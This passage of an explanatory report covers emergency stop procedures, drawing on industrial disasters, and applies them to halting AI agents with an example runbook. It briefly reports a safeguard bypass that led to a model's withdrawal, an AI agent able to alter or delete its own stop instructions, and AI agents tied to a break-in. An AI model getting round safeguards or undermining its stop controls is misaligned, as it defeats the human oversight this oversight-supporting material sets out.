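| 22:50 | The gas line to a third platform, MCP-01, bursts |
| 23:00 | Claymore starts shutting down oil production |
| 23:20 | The gas line to Claymore bursts |

According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of Cullen's report, managers on the neighbouring platforms knew that Piper Alpha had a problem but not how bad it was. They assumed someone would tell them to shut down if necessary, but the explosion had cut off the people most likely to do so.

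Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* says crews on other platforms could see the fire but did not feel empowered to stop production without instructions from shore. According to The Maritime Executive's *July 6 1988 The Piper Alpha Disaster*, the manager of the Claymore platform kept pumping because the control centre of Occidental, which operated both Claymore and Piper Alpha, had not given him permission to shut down. The managers had also not been trained for an emergency on another platform.

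According to the timeline in SPE's *Piper Alpha* (2024), Tartan's manager ordered a halt to gas exports before the first line burst, but The Maritime Executive reports that Tartan kept pumping. Whether Tartan stopped probably made little difference. Its line already held about 450 tonnes of gas, according to figures in *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990), and Macleod and Richardson conclude that nobody could have emptied the gas lines fast enough to prevent the disaster.

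However, they think stopping the oil would probably have helped. They also consider Piper Alpha doomed once the first gas line burst, which suggests the managers had at most 20 minutes to act. Tartan started shutting down its oil production about 20 minutes too late, and Claymore about 40 minutes too late.

The managers could have acted sooner under a standing instruction to stop pumping oil whenever they saw a fire on Piper Alpha or lost contact with it for five minutes. Such a rule would sometimes have interrupted production because of a broken radio, but the lost production would have been easier to weigh in an office beforehand than on a platform that night.

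### California's refinery rule

On 6 August 2012 a chemical release and fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, led the state to review refinery safety. CalChamber's *Oil Refineries Focus of New Process Safety Management Regulation* (2017) traces the state's new refinery rule back to that review. The rule took effect in October 2017. Its text, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, requires procedures that give people three kinds of authority:

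- Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
- Any employee may recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut down all or part of a process because of a safety hazard.
- The qualified operator in charge may order the shutdown.

A refinery has good reason to let anyone raise the alarm but only people who know how to shut it down order a shutdown. Refineries, like chemical plants, must be shut down in a set sequence, which a contractor who sees a leak may not know. But the contractor needs to be able to raise the alarm, because they may be the only person who has seen the leak.

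The rule also lets an operator close to the equipment decide, whereas Claymore's manager waited for permission from a control centre. A refinery operator may still lose time by calling a senior manager first, but the rule does not require the call.

Employers must document both recommendations and shutdowns. If an operator rejects a recommendation and the unit later catches fire, investigators can find out who made the recommendation and when, which gives the operator a reason to take it seriously. The stop-work clause sets no deadline for a reply, so an employer would be wise to add one.

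A later bill, SB 966 in the California Legislature's 2025–26 session, contains the same three kinds of authority. The California Department of Industrial Relations (2026) has proposed clarifying the refinery rule's wording in response to a lawsuit by the Western States Petroleum Association, an industry group.

Suddenly halting an AI agent can do damage, for example if it is moving records between databases. For such an agent, a company could have anyone who sees a problem recommend a stop to a named engineer who knows how to stop the move cleanly. Anyone should be able to stop an agent that drafts marketing emails, because going through an engineer would only add delay.

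### How sure a person needs to be

Someone who suspects trouble can make two mistakes: stopping a system that is working properly or leaving a harmful one running. Let p be the probability that the trouble is real, F the cost of a false stop, and H the harm that a stop would prevent. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if nothing is wrong. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × H. Stopping is therefore the better choice when

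p × H > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + H)

Suppose the employee in the earlier example sees an agent deleting customer records and isn't sure whether it should be. Halting it needlessly would cost $2,000 in delayed work, and halting it in time would prevent $38,000 of damage. The threshold is 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 38,000), or 5%. If the employee thinks there is a 10% chance that the deletions are a mistake, stopping the agent has an expected cost of $1,800 and letting it continue $3,800, so the employee should stop it. At 3%, the expected costs are $1,940 and $1,140, so the employee should let it continue.

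People who stop a system when they see a 5% chance of an emergency will be wrong 19 times out of 20. Catching the one real emergency means accepting those false stops, and a company that treats each of them as an error will teach its staff to wait for more evidence than it wants them to.

Nobody can estimate a probability to the nearest percentage point during an incident. The company should do the calculation beforehand and turn it into a rule with a trigger that people can recognise, such as "stop the agent if it deletes more than 50 records that nobody asked it to delete".

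The threshold depends heavily on what goes into F and H. The table changes one assumption at a time, with invented figures.

| Situation | F | H | Stop if the chance of trouble exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2,000 | $38,000 | 5% |
| The employee counts only personal costs | $1,000 | $500 | 67% |
| Half the damage is already done | $2,000 | $19,000 | 9.5% |
| Each false stop makes staff less responsive | $2,380 | $38,000 | 5.9% |
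| The halt itself does $10,000 of damage | $12,000 | $28,000 | 30% |

**Personal costs.** The employee deciding whether to order a stop doesn't pay the company's costs. A false stop might lead to embarrassment and an awkward meeting, valued here at $1,000. Missing a real problem might cost the employee only $500, because other people share the blame. If the probability of a real problem is between 5% and 67%, the company would want a stop, but the employee would have a reason to wait. Managers can narrow this gap by promising not to blame anyone for a reasonable false stop, and by keeping that promise the first time one is expensive.

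The pilots show the limits of this remedy. Few of them worked for airlines that punished go-arounds, and most landed anyway because the approach did not seem dangerous. Someone who thinks the chance of trouble is 1% won't stop if the threshold for stopping is 5%, however forgiving the boss is. Blajev and Curtis recommend following up every unstable landing, including those that ended well, without punishing the pilots. Most organisations would more naturally investigate false stops, because those visibly interrupt work, while a missed stop that ends harmlessly leaves nothing to investigate.

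**Waiting for evidence.** H covers only the harm that a stop can still prevent, so it shrinks as the damage proceeds. An employee who spends half the emergency gathering evidence then needs stronger evidence to justify a stop than they did at the start. Late in an incident, the harm still preventable may be too small to justify a stop, but that doesn't mean waiting was sensible.

People may lose trust in alarms and stop responding if most turn out to be false. Suppose each false stop makes staff one percentage point less likely to act in the next real emergency. With $38,000 at stake, this adds $380 to the cost of a false stop and raises the threshold for stopping from 5% to 5.9%. The effect is small here but would grow if the company had many emergencies or its staff lost patience faster.

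Judging by the go-around rules, people can lose trust in a rule that requires too many stops. Blajev and Curtis concede that existing guidance may require go-arounds when the risk is very low, and they propose letting crews relax some limits under set conditions. For example, an airline might normally require a go-around if the aircraft hasn't touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. Before descending to a long, dry runway, the crew could agree to allow ten seconds instead. Because they would have made the exception calmly, they might take the ten-second limit more seriously.

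Stopping can itself be dangerous. Pilots report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Halting an AI agent can also leave its work half-finished in a way that does damage. If the halt does damage D whether or not the trouble is real, D adds to the cost of a false stop (F) and subtracts from the harm that a justified stop prevents (H). The threshold becomes (F + D) ÷ (F + H), where F and H exclude D. With $10,000 of damage, it rises from 5% to 30%. If D is greater than H, that kind of halt is never worthwhile, and the company needs a gentler one.

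### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether there was an emergency. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company had given only to selected organisations, but Fable 5 had filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

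On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that it had found a way round Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, and Fable was offline by Friday night.

| Period on Friday 12 June (Eastern time) | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | Hours | Officials try to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable |
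| 1 p.m. to about 5:30 p.m. | About 4.5 hours | Anthropic has a demand by telephone but no written order |
| About 5:30 p.m. to about 10 p.m. | Up to about 4.5 hours | Anthropic has a written order, and users lose access |

A source at Anthropic told Axios that in a 1 p.m. call, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. That deadline would have passed at 2:30 p.m., three hours before the written order arrived. Officials described the earlier talks, but Axios did not report their version of the deadline.

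At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using them. Perez explains that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Cutting off all users instead of only foreign nationals increased F, the losses the stop caused the company and its customers.

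The administration and Anthropic blame each other. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the matter seriously and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. In Axios' *They screwed us*, a source says the company initially refused to do anything. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, and a source close to the company denies that Anthropic refused to resolve the issue.

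Anthropic also argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the government's response was out of proportion to the findings. According to Perez, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

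The company thought serious trouble was unlikely and stood to lose much from a false stop, while officials saw a greater danger and would have lost less from one. By their own estimates, they could both have been acting sensibly. Neither side's incentives will settle such a disagreement during an emergency, which is a reason to decide beforehand who has the final say and what evidence they need.

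The published times don't show how quickly Anthropic could switch off a model. The 4.5 hours before the letter were mostly a dispute over authority, as were the talks earlier that day. After the letter, Anthropic read the order, found that it could not be applied to foreign users alone, did the engineering, and possibly talked with officials again. The engineering therefore took at most about 4.5 hours and may have taken minutes. If it took 30 minutes, a faster switch would have saved at most half an hour of the nine hours between the telephone call and the loss of access.

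The restoration took longer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method Amazon had demonstrated. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. Such a scale could shorten the next argument, because both sides could agree in advance which rating calls for a withdrawal.

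### Three ways to reduce hesitation

Putting one person in charge of the decision makes it clear whose job it is. That person needs explicit authority to stop the system without asking anyone else, since Claymore had a manager and he still waited for permission. They also need a deputy for when they are asleep, on a plane or busy with another emergency. A rule such as "if neither of them answers within two minutes, whoever is on duty decides" lets staff act when calls go unanswered.

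**Authorising anyone** to order a stop removes the wait for a particular person and suits systems that people can halt safely and with little disruption. But permission alone doesn't make people act. Anyone could have stopped the escalator at Davis station, but riders walked past. When several people are watching, each may assume that someone else has better information or has already acted.

Letting many people stop an AI agent is less risky if fewer people can restart it. An organisation could let anyone who can see the agent pause it, and allow only a named engineer to resume it after checking what happened. A mistaken pause would then cause a delay. Where even a pause is dangerous, California's division between recommending a stop and ordering one is safer.

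**Stopping by default.** An organisation can also arrange for the system to stop unless someone objects, so that hesitation leads to a stop. An aircraft on an unstable approach keeps descending while its pilots decide, so in practice the default is to land, even though the rules require a go-around. Claymore's default was to keep pumping. With an AI agent, a serious alert could instead start a five-minute countdown, after which the harness halts the agent unless a named person has looked at the alert and chosen to continue.

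A longer countdown gives someone more time to dismiss a false alarm, but it also lets a real problem do more damage. Suppose an alert has a 10% chance of being real, a real problem does $1,000 of damage a minute, and a false stop costs $2,000. A five-minute countdown adds at most $5,000 of damage if the problem is real, so its expected cost is at most $500. If someone on duty would recognise and dismiss a false alarm 80% of the time, the countdown saves an expected 0.9 × 0.8 × $2,000, or $1,440, in false stops, which makes it worth having during the day. If nobody is watching at night, the countdown saves nothing, so the agent should halt immediately.

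This design fails if people learn to dismiss every alert. A tired engineer who has clicked "continue" 50 times will probably click it again, much as most pilots on an unstable approach land anyway. The harness can require a short reason before the agent continues, and a manager can review those reasons each week. Unlike a form on the stop button, this slows only the decision to continue. If most of the reasons are good, the alert is too sensitive, and the company should adjust it before people stop reading it.

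## Written procedures for stopping

A rule such as "stop the agent if it deletes more than 50 records that nobody asked it to delete" helps only if the person on duty can find it and act on it. Organisations usually put such rules in a runbook, a written procedure that lists the steps responders should follow, in order, in a given kind of incident.

A runbook sets out in advance what counts as an emergency, which button to press and what to check afterwards, so people under pressure don't have to remember it or work it out. In the SPAR-H example, giving the stressed novice an adequate procedure cut the calculated chance of failure from 75% to 13%, more than any other single improvement. The lower figure applies only if the novice opens the procedure and its instructions suit the emergency.

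### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million because one of its programs flooded the market with orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong.

Knight was adding a feature to the program that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. The new code reused an on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting switched on Power Peg. Power Peg should have stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not tested the function again. The program made 4 million trades from 212 customer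 orders in about 45 minutes.

Knight's staff had chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., 97 automatic emails about a "Power Peg disabled" error went to a group of employees, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and people generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account would have passed its $2 million limit in about a second at the day's average rate, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, so whoever was watching had to know the figure.

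Knight had no procedure to guide its staff through a serious incident. The technology team searched for the fault while the program stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a common response to a software failure, but here the fault was in the old code, so incoming orders then switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

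Disconnecting the program from the market would have worked whichever code was at fault. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so a rule that led someone to disconnect after five minutes might have kept it to around $50 million. This estimate is rough because the loss also depended on share prices and did not build up evenly. Disconnecting would have left some customers' orders unfilled, but that would probably have cost far less than $10 million a minute.

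An automatic limit would have been even better, because software could have halted the orders within seconds. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for this program.

Knight had made only narrow changes to its procedures after earlier mistakes. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed how that system operated and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges over the 2012 incident. SEC (2013) describes the case as the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule.

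An organisation that writes a new procedure after each accident eventually has many procedures, and responders have to work out what kind of accident they are facing before they can choose which to follow.

### Starting with symptoms

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, operators of American nuclear plants had to diagnose the cause of an accident to know which steps in their procedures to follow (Lochbaum, 2016, *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*). Even after a correct diagnosis, the procedures gave them little help if the required equipment was broken.

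At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The operators concluded from a gauge that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

After the accident, the industry moved to symptom-based procedures. The NRC's *Task HF4* says the objective is to keep the plant in a safe state, including by controlling an upset without first having to diagnose the event that started it. Operators monitor a few functions that keep radioactive material contained, such as cooling the core, and act to restore any that are failing. If the core is short of water, they add more, whether the water is escaping through a broken pipe or a stuck valve. They still have to find the leak, but they can add water before they find it.

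Suppose a customer-service agent starts paying out far too many refunds. The cause might be a faulty update, a customer who has tricked the model, a bug that sends each refund twice, or a thief using the agent's credential. With a separate runbook for each cause, staff would have to identify the cause while the payments continued. A single runbook could let them stop the payments without knowing the cause. The first step would be to halt the agent if refunds exceed a set amount. The second would be to revoke the agent's credential if refunds continue, as they would if a thief were using it.

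The weakness of this approach is that different problems can have the same symptoms. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, an early assessment of the new nuclear procedures, found them promising in theory but raised this concern. A burst of refunds, for example, might have a harmless cause such as a product recall. The first action in a symptom-based runbook therefore has to be acceptable for all the likely causes, including harmless ones. Pausing refunds for 20 minutes during a recall would annoy customers, but they would still get their money.

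Writing good procedures also proved harder than requiring them. The NRC began auditing the new ones in 1984, and by 1986 it was warning the industry that many plants did not seem to be developing or introducing them properly. In early 1988 it stopped checking whether plants had followed their own plans for writing procedures and concentrated on whether the procedures were technically sound and usable. A company reviewing its AI runbooks could easily repeat the earlier mistake by checking only that each one exists and has an owner. It would learn more by giving a runbook to an employee who didn't write it and asking them to find the stop control.

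### What to memorise and what to print

Airline pilots memorise the first few actions for certain emergencies and read the rest from a checklist. If an airliner loses cabin pressure at cruising altitude, the pilots may have less than a minute before they can no longer think clearly, so they put on their oxygen masks from memory before one of them reads the checklist.

The memorised part of a procedure has to be short, because people forget long lists, and it should contain only actions that can't wait for somebody to find the page. It also relies on people recognising the emergency, which Boeing assumed pilots would do when it assessed the 737 MAX.

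Memorised actions are also hard to change. A company can replace a written procedure overnight, but its staff will still remember the old one. Similarly, some OpenClaw users may still type "wait".

For most AI agents, staff could memorise just "press stop, then open the runbook". This suits an agent that is safe to halt, such as one that answers customers. If a sudden halt could do serious damage, as with an agent moving records between databases, staff should open the runbook first, and the company should make sure they can reach it quickly.

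### Crisis checklists in the operating theatre

Some of the best evidence that written procedures help people in a crisis comes from surgery. *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that Arriaga and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. In the trial, 17 operating-theatre teams went through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest, massive bleeding and severe allergic reactions. Each team used crisis checklists in half of its scenarios, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the other half. Physicians then watched the videos and scored the teams on 47 key steps.

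The teams missed 6% of the steps when they had the checklists and 23% when they didn't. Every team did better with the checklists. The result hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the hospital, the scenario, and any learning or tiredness during the day.

This is a large effect, but the trial measured whether teams carried out the steps, not whether patients survived. Few surgeons took part. The checklists were kept at the anaesthesia machine and the nurses' work area, so nobody had to search for them, and people who spend a day in a simulator expect something to go wrong. Even so, some participants started using a checklist but put it down during the crisis. Others asked who should read it aloud, and whether to open it at the first sign of trouble or only when they had run out of ideas.

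Other simulation studies have mostly found similar results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites a study on a simulated surgical ward in which a written aid cut missed steps from 33% to 10%. *Factors associated with the use of cognitive aids in operating room crises* (Alidina, Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues, 2018) cites a review in which 10 of 13 simulation studies found fewer errors and greater efficiency with such aids. In two of the three exceptions, the clinicians had not been trained to use the aids.

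But a checklist doesn't guarantee a good performance. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Impact of Two Different Cognitive Aid Bundle*, 27 anaesthesia teams tried a branched design and a step-by-step one. They missed a median of 27% of the critical steps with the branched design and 29% with the other. These figures aren't comparable with the 6% in the earlier trial, because the researchers used different scenarios and scored different steps. When the teams could choose a design for their last scenario, 21 of the 27 chose the branched one.

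*Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* reports a randomised trial in which primary care teams practised emergencies in their own clinics. The checklists made no significant difference. Staff used the adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly in 76% of cases, which suggests one reason. A checklist can remind people to give adrenaline, but they must already know how to use the injector. Similarly, the instruction "revoke the agent's credential" is little help to an employee who has never seen the page for doing it.

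### Whether people open the checklist

Clinicians often don't use checklists in real emergencies. Clebone, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?*, surveyed the anaesthesia department of a Chicago hospital in 2016 and 2017. Between the two surveys, the hospital put laminated cards in the top drawer of every anaesthesia machine, labelled the drawers and gave lectures on the cards. Staff reported using a written aid in 6% of critical events before the campaign and 9% after it, so it made little difference.

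It did change their reasons. Mentions of "not available" fell from 50 to 17, and mentions of "another person running crisis" fell from 25 to 13. The most common reason overall was that people felt they didn't need the aid, usually because they already knew what to do, and some of them were surely right. The hospital also had no card for some common problems, such as low blood pressure, and the answers rely on one hospital's staff remembering the previous few months. Still, the survey shows that putting a good page within reach is not enough to make people read it.

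Surveys that ask about use more generally give higher figures. Six to nine months after two American hospital organisations introduced the crisis checklists, Gawande and colleagues found that 17% of respondents had used them in at least one case, although some had used them only for study or planning. Alidina and colleagues surveyed people who had downloaded such aids, and 709 of the 1,700 who gave usable responses (42%) had not put the aid into use. Among 368 American respondents whose facilities had introduced one and who gave a clear answer, 65% reported regular use in the relevant emergencies.

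The 65% is probably too high, because only 14% of the people invited took part and they decided for themselves what "regular" meant. Regular use was more common where managers supported the aid and staff had time to train. Each extra step taken to introduce it, such as a pilot test or refresher training, was associated with about 50% higher odds of regular use. Hospitals that take more steps may simply care more about safety already, but training is still sensible to try.

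A company should expect that most of its engineers, like the anaesthetists, will think they know how to stop the agent, and that some will be wrong. It can put the first lines of the runbook in the alert itself rather than rely on people to fetch it. The runbook should also let people jump to the line they need. Clebone and colleagues note that pilots go through a checklist in order, whereas anaesthetists often "sample" one for a single fact, such as a drug dose. Similarly, an engineer who has already pressed the stop button may only want to know how to confirm the halt.

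Writing a stop procedure can be useful even if few people read it. Hospitals in Gawande and colleagues' project found missing equipment and awkward processes when they tested their checklists. One hospital set up a paging system so that a single message would bring the right people and equipment to the room. A company that tries to write down how to stop its agent may likewise find that nobody on the night shift has the password.

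### Facebook's outage of October 2021

Facebook, now Meta, disappeared from the internet for about six hours on 4 October 2021, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). The company's engineers knew about the failure but couldn't reach the machines they needed to repair.

Facebook (2021) explains that engineers doing routine maintenance ran a command to assess the capacity of the network connecting its data centres, and accidentally disconnected all of them. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The servers that tell other computers where to find Facebook detected the lost connection and withdrew themselves from the internet, as designed.

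This also broke many of the internal tools that engineers normally use to investigate. Their ordinary remote access was down, and so was their "out-of-band" access, a separate route meant for such emergencies. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where security measures slowed their entry and made the equipment hard to modify. Facebook still considered these measures worth the slower recovery, since they protect it from attackers every day.

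Written instructions can fail in the same way as the tools and access described in Facebook's account. A runbook kept on an internal website is unreachable if the network that carries the site has failed. If staff need the same company login for the runbook, the agent's console and the backup control, a broken login system locks them out of all three. An AI agent that can edit the company's documents may also be able to alter or delete the instructions for stopping it.

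Meta has since built BellJar, a framework that looks for such dependencies by testing what software needs in order to recover under worst-case conditions (Meta, 2022). Engineers list the capabilities that will still be available in the test and the steps of the recovery runbook they want to try. If a step needs something that isn't on the list, they can find out before a real outage.

The tests don't remove the need for a backup. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) reports that they helped find most, if not all, of the circular dependencies in Twine, the system that runs Meta's services. Some of Twine's own services run on Twine, so after a complete power loss, Twine and those services could each be waiting for the other to start. Meta therefore built a separate recovery kit that can start those services from outside Twine.

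A smaller company can do a crude version of this in an afternoon. Someone disconnects a laptop from the office network, signs out of the company login, and tries to open the runbook and reach the backup control. If they can't, the company needs a printed copy and a separate way to log in. Printed copies should carry a date because they become outdated, and they should not contain passwords.

### An example runbook

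The following page is an invented example for a customer-service agent that can issue refunds through an outside payment company. In this example, halting the agent is fairly harmless because human staff can take over its conversations.

| Stopping the refund agent | What to do |
|---|---|
| Stop if | Refunds pass $5,000 in any ten minutes, or two customers receive refunds they didn't ask for. You do not need to know why. |
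| Who decides | Whoever is on duty at the support desk, without asking anyone. If you are not on duty, call the desk on 4400. If nobody answers within two minutes, stop the agent yourself. |
| Stop the agent | Press the red STOP REFUND AGENT button. It is at the top right of the Agents page and in every refund alert. Do not type a request to the agent. |
| If that fails | If "Halted" does not appear within 30 seconds, take the duty phone from the support desk. Open the payment company's site (first bookmark), then Access keys, then "refund-agent", and press Revoke. If you can't log in, call the emergency number on the back of this page and ask the payment company to block refunds. |
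| Confirm | Watch the payment company's own list of transactions for five minutes. If a new refund appears, revoke the key even if the Agents page shows "Halted". Cancel refunds marked "pending". |
| Keep | Do not update, restart or delete anything. Save the agent's log and the list of refunds. Write down when you saw the first sign, when you pressed stop and when the last refund went out. Send waiting customers to human staff. |
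| Restart | Only the head of payments or their deputy may restart the agent, after finding the cause and checking for scheduled refunds. |

The trigger is a symptom, as in the nuclear procedures, and it gives staff the guidance on when to disconnect that Knight's staff lacked. The company would set the $5,000 limit by weighing the harm from a false stop against the harm a stop prevents. Knight's staff had to remember their limit, so the refund alert should show both the limit and the current total. With a definite trigger, staff also know when to open the checklist, which was a question for the surgical teams.

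The duty desk can act without permission because Claymore's manager lost time waiting for permission. Naming one desk also makes people less likely to assume that someone else is running the response. The Chicago anaesthetists gave that assumption as one reason for not using their cards. The two-minute rule covers times when the desk is empty or busy, but it works only if the company has given other staff access to the button.

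One button in a stated place follows ISO's single-action rule, and putting it in the alert means people don't have to remember where it is. The warning against typing a request is based on Summer Yue's four messages to OpenClaw.

Lochbaum describes the old nuclear procedures as little help when equipment failed, and the backup route addresses that weakness. It uses a different company's website, a different login and a phone with its own mobile connection, so an outage like Facebook's would be less likely to disable both routes. The agent needs its own access key, because revoking a shared key would also stop refunds that human staff issue.

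To confirm the halt, staff check the payment company's records, because that company moves the money. Knight's monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and produced inaccurate reports, and a company's own dashboard could do the same. The payment company's list may also lag, so the runbook has staff watch it for five minutes.

The procedure bans updates because Knight's attempted repair spread the fault to seven more servers. The ban also preserves the evidence engineers need to find the cause. The procedure limits who may restart the agent, in line with ISO's requirement for a deliberate reset. It includes a check for scheduled refunds because some software, such as Claude Cowork, runs missed tasks when someone reopens it.

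The company can estimate what an incident would cost even if everyone follows the page. Suppose the agent pays out $1,000 a minute in wrongful refunds. It reaches the $5,000 alert trigger after five minutes, and an employee takes another minute to press the button. If the button fails, the employee waits 30 seconds and then needs two minutes to revoke the key, so the company loses $8,500 in total. Lowering the trigger to $2,000 would save $3,000 but produce more false stops. Staff need to practise the page before anyone can trust the one-minute and two-minute estimates.

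### Comparison with published AI guidance

The example runbook's backup is to revoke the payment key, which stops new refunds and leaves the rest of the service running. The two measures in the National Cyber Security Centre's interim advice are cutting off the network or the model. Cutting off the model could leave a script running, and cutting off the network could disconnect customers mid-conversation. The network cut would be the better backup for an agent with access to many services, because staff might otherwise have to revoke a dozen keys.

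The runbook cancels pending refunds but doesn't recover money that has already reached customers, so it provides only part of the reversal that the Singapore Consensus report calls for. Recovering that money would need a separate procedure, which can wait until the next morning. The runbook does include simple versions of two tasks that the report lists for retiring an agent (preserving evidence and dealing with background tasks), because the staff who restart an agent after an emergency need them too.

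General guidance can describe the abilities a company should have, but it can't give the name of a button or the duty desk's phone number. Each company has to add those details for each agent and correct them whenever a supplier redesigns its website.

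## Drills: what they train and what they measure

A drill can replace the example runbook's one-minute and two-minute estimates with measurements, and it gives staff practice at the same time.

People practise only the steps that a drill makes them take. The fire drill in Castel and colleagues' building, for example, taught nobody where the extinguishers were.

### Four kinds of drill

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an incident without touching the real system. It's cheap and can't break anything, and it quickly exposes disagreements about who may order a stop. But the organiser announces the problem, so nobody has to notice it. The exercise also doesn't test whether people can carry out the steps, because a participant can say "we revoke the credential" even if nobody in the room could find the right page in ten minutes.

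RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a tabletop exercise in which participants played the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security, and recommended a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main needs to emerge was working out who was behind the attack. This finding is useful, since OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. But the exercise gave participants no control to find or operate.

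In a walk-through, a person goes to the actual control, logs in if necessary, and stops short of using it. This is the easiest way to discover an expired password or a button that moved in the last redesign. The SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, suggests that organisations ask how long it would take to replace every credential, and when they last did it for real rather than on paper. A walk-through is somewhere between a paper exercise and a real one.

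A simulator session uses a copy of the system, so people can press the button without consequences. The copy has to include whatever makes the real emergency difficult, such as the alarms that were missing from Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX. A company could build a simulator for its agents from a test version of the console, fake customer records and a realistic stream of alerts.

In a live drill, people operate the real control on a real or realistic system. It can cover all five steps, but it carries the risks of a false stop.

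| Drill | Noticing | Deciding | Finding | Operating | Confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | No | Yes | In words only | No | No |
| Walk-through | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Simulator session | If nobody warns them | Yes | If the copy matches the real console | On the copy | On the copy |
| Live drill | If nobody warns them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the example of the deleted customer records, searching for the control took six of the nine minutes. A ten-minute walk-through would probably have revealed this problem, which a tabletop exercise would have missed. A company that has never held a drill should therefore start with walk-throughs, although tabletop exercises are easier to schedule and look better in a report to the board.

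### Pilots and the emergencies they expect

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies more than almost anyone. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a test of how well that practice carries over to less familiar situations. The NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when an emergency unfolded as it does in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways.

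The pilots knew how to respond to each emergency, since they had just done it, but they lacked practice in recognising it. Geven points out that routine drills skip this step because everyone knows what is coming and when. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots tend to respond to unusual situations by following patterns they have seen before, which would help to explain the errors.

Researchers in Delft, the Netherlands, later tried a remedy. They had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated light aircraft of a largely unfamiliar type through 14 practice runs with engine or rudder failures. They made the practice predictable for ten of the pilots by telling them beforehand what would fail and repeating the same kind of run several times in a row. The other ten flew a mixture of failures in changing conditions, and before each new pair of runs they learned only that something would go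 wrong. Both groups spent about half an hour at the controls.

All 20 then took a test that combined the failures in a new way. One engine gradually lost power during take-off, the rudder later lost most of its effect, and the pilot had to land at an unfamiliar airport. Nine of the ten pilots who had varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had predictable practice. Of the other eight, four lost control in the air and four came down somewhere else.

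This is a big difference for half an hour of practice. The pilots with varied practice handled the engine failure better once they knew about it, but they were no quicker to name it. Both groups took a little over 20 seconds, and the pilots with varied practice had been slower to identify failures while practising. In a separate test with a faulty airspeed indicator, which neither group had practised, the researchers found no significant difference. The groups were also small, and some pilots were assigned by hand to balance them. The tests followed soon after the practice, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts.

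For a company with AI agents, this is a good reason to vary its drills. If the refund agent overpays at ten o'clock in every drill, staff learn to expect it. The organiser could instead have the agent send refunds to the wrong customers, make the main console unavailable, or hold the drill while the usual decision-maker is on a plane. Some alerts should turn out to be harmless, so that staff also practise deciding whether to stop the agent. But the airspeed result suggests that refund drills, however varied, won't prepare anyone to halt a database migration, which needs its own drill.

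### How quickly skills fade

Resuscitation is a good skill for studying forgetting, because hospitals teach it to many people who seldom use it. In a trial published in 2019, Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues randomly assigned health workers to practise on a manikin every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, the researchers tested whether each person could do chest compressions to a demanding standard.

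| Time between practice sessions | Share who met the standard after a year |
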